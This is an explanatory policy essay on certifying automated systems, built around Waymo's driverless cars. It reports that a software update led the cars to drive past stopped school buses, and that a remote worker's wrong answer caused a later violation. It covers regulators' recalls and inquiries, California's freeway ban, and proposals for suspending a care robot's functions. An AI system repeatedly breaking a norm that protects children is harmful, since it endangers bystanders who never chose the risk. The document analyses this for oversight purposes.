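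Outside researchers have found a smaller but still large advantage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, reports its study in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, than human drivers. The institute warns that the federal reporting system is too weak to continuously monitor a much larger fleet. Companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for Waymo's competitors.

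### The school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. In September 2025 Waymo's cars began to stop for these buses and then drive past them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the national road safety regulator, attributes this to a software update. The cars had two sensible norms, which were to stay put for a school bus and to keep out of the way of buses. The update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and it then sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, so the car drove on. The norm about blocking buses was older than the update and had not caused this behaviour before.

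Waymo found the first known case through its own monitoring on 22 September, without anyone having issued a citation for it. The company identified the cause in October, updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November and announced a recall in December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

The violations continued after the recall. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker in Michigan whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. This preliminary account, from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), suggests a different cause from the one the recall addressed. Testing the software alone would not have revealed it, because the error came from the worker the software relied on.

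In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It found that most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished the update. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six, and that in one of these violations a student was crossing the street. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no school-bus citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging but limited evidence, because schools close for the summer and the first known violation led to no citation either.

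None of this showed up in the crash figures, because the cars hit nobody. A rate of citations per mile would not have helped much either. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week in autumn 2025, so the 12 citations amount to less than one per million miles. The relevant measure is how often a car that meets a stopped school bus drives past it, but nobody has published the number of such meetings.

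Five human drivers also passed the bus in Austin that morning, four of them while the Waymo car was waiting. But the law requires all drivers to stop, and a careful driver does. Waymo's cars also share software, so a fault in one is likely to recur across the fleet. The children at risk, unlike the passengers, had not chosen the taxi. A good average is a reason to keep the cars on the road, but it does not excuse repeated breaches of a norm that protects particular people. A certificate would need a separate limit for passing school buses, like the limit on overriding refusals in the care robot's certificate.

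### Who may suspend a certificate

Taking all of Waymo's cars off the road might also have led to injuries. By the company's figures, human drivers have about three more injury crashes per million miles than its cars do. If people had driven Waymo's two million miles a week instead, there might have been about six more injury crashes each week. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating only at the times when children are usually picked up and dropped off.

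Regulators can impose limits of this kind. California's 2026 rules let its Department of Motor Vehicles restrict where, how fast and in what weather a company's automated vehicles drive, and how many it operates, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. On 11 November 2026 the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after they had repeatedly driven into construction zones. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city. The company's impressive crash comparison leaves out freeways, so it could not count against this decision.

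Waymo had restricted freeway driving earlier in the year, and NHTSA published its recall over construction zones in June. Since the problem came back, a certifying body should not lift a restriction merely because the company promises another repair. The California ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*. The certifying body should decide beforehand what evidence of correction it will accept, including new tests of the norm the machine broke.

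The maker of the care robot should be required to suspend a faulty function at once, and the certifying body should have the power to order the suspension if the maker hesitates. The body should withdraw the certificate if the maker conceals records or repeated repairs fail. Switching off the fall function overnight could harm users, because some families will have come to depend on it. If the robot starts overriding too many refusals, the maker could route its calls to a nurse who speaks to the user before sending anyone. If the robot starts missing falls, the maker has to warn every household and arrange other help, such as a pendant alarm or a daily visit, before turning the function off.
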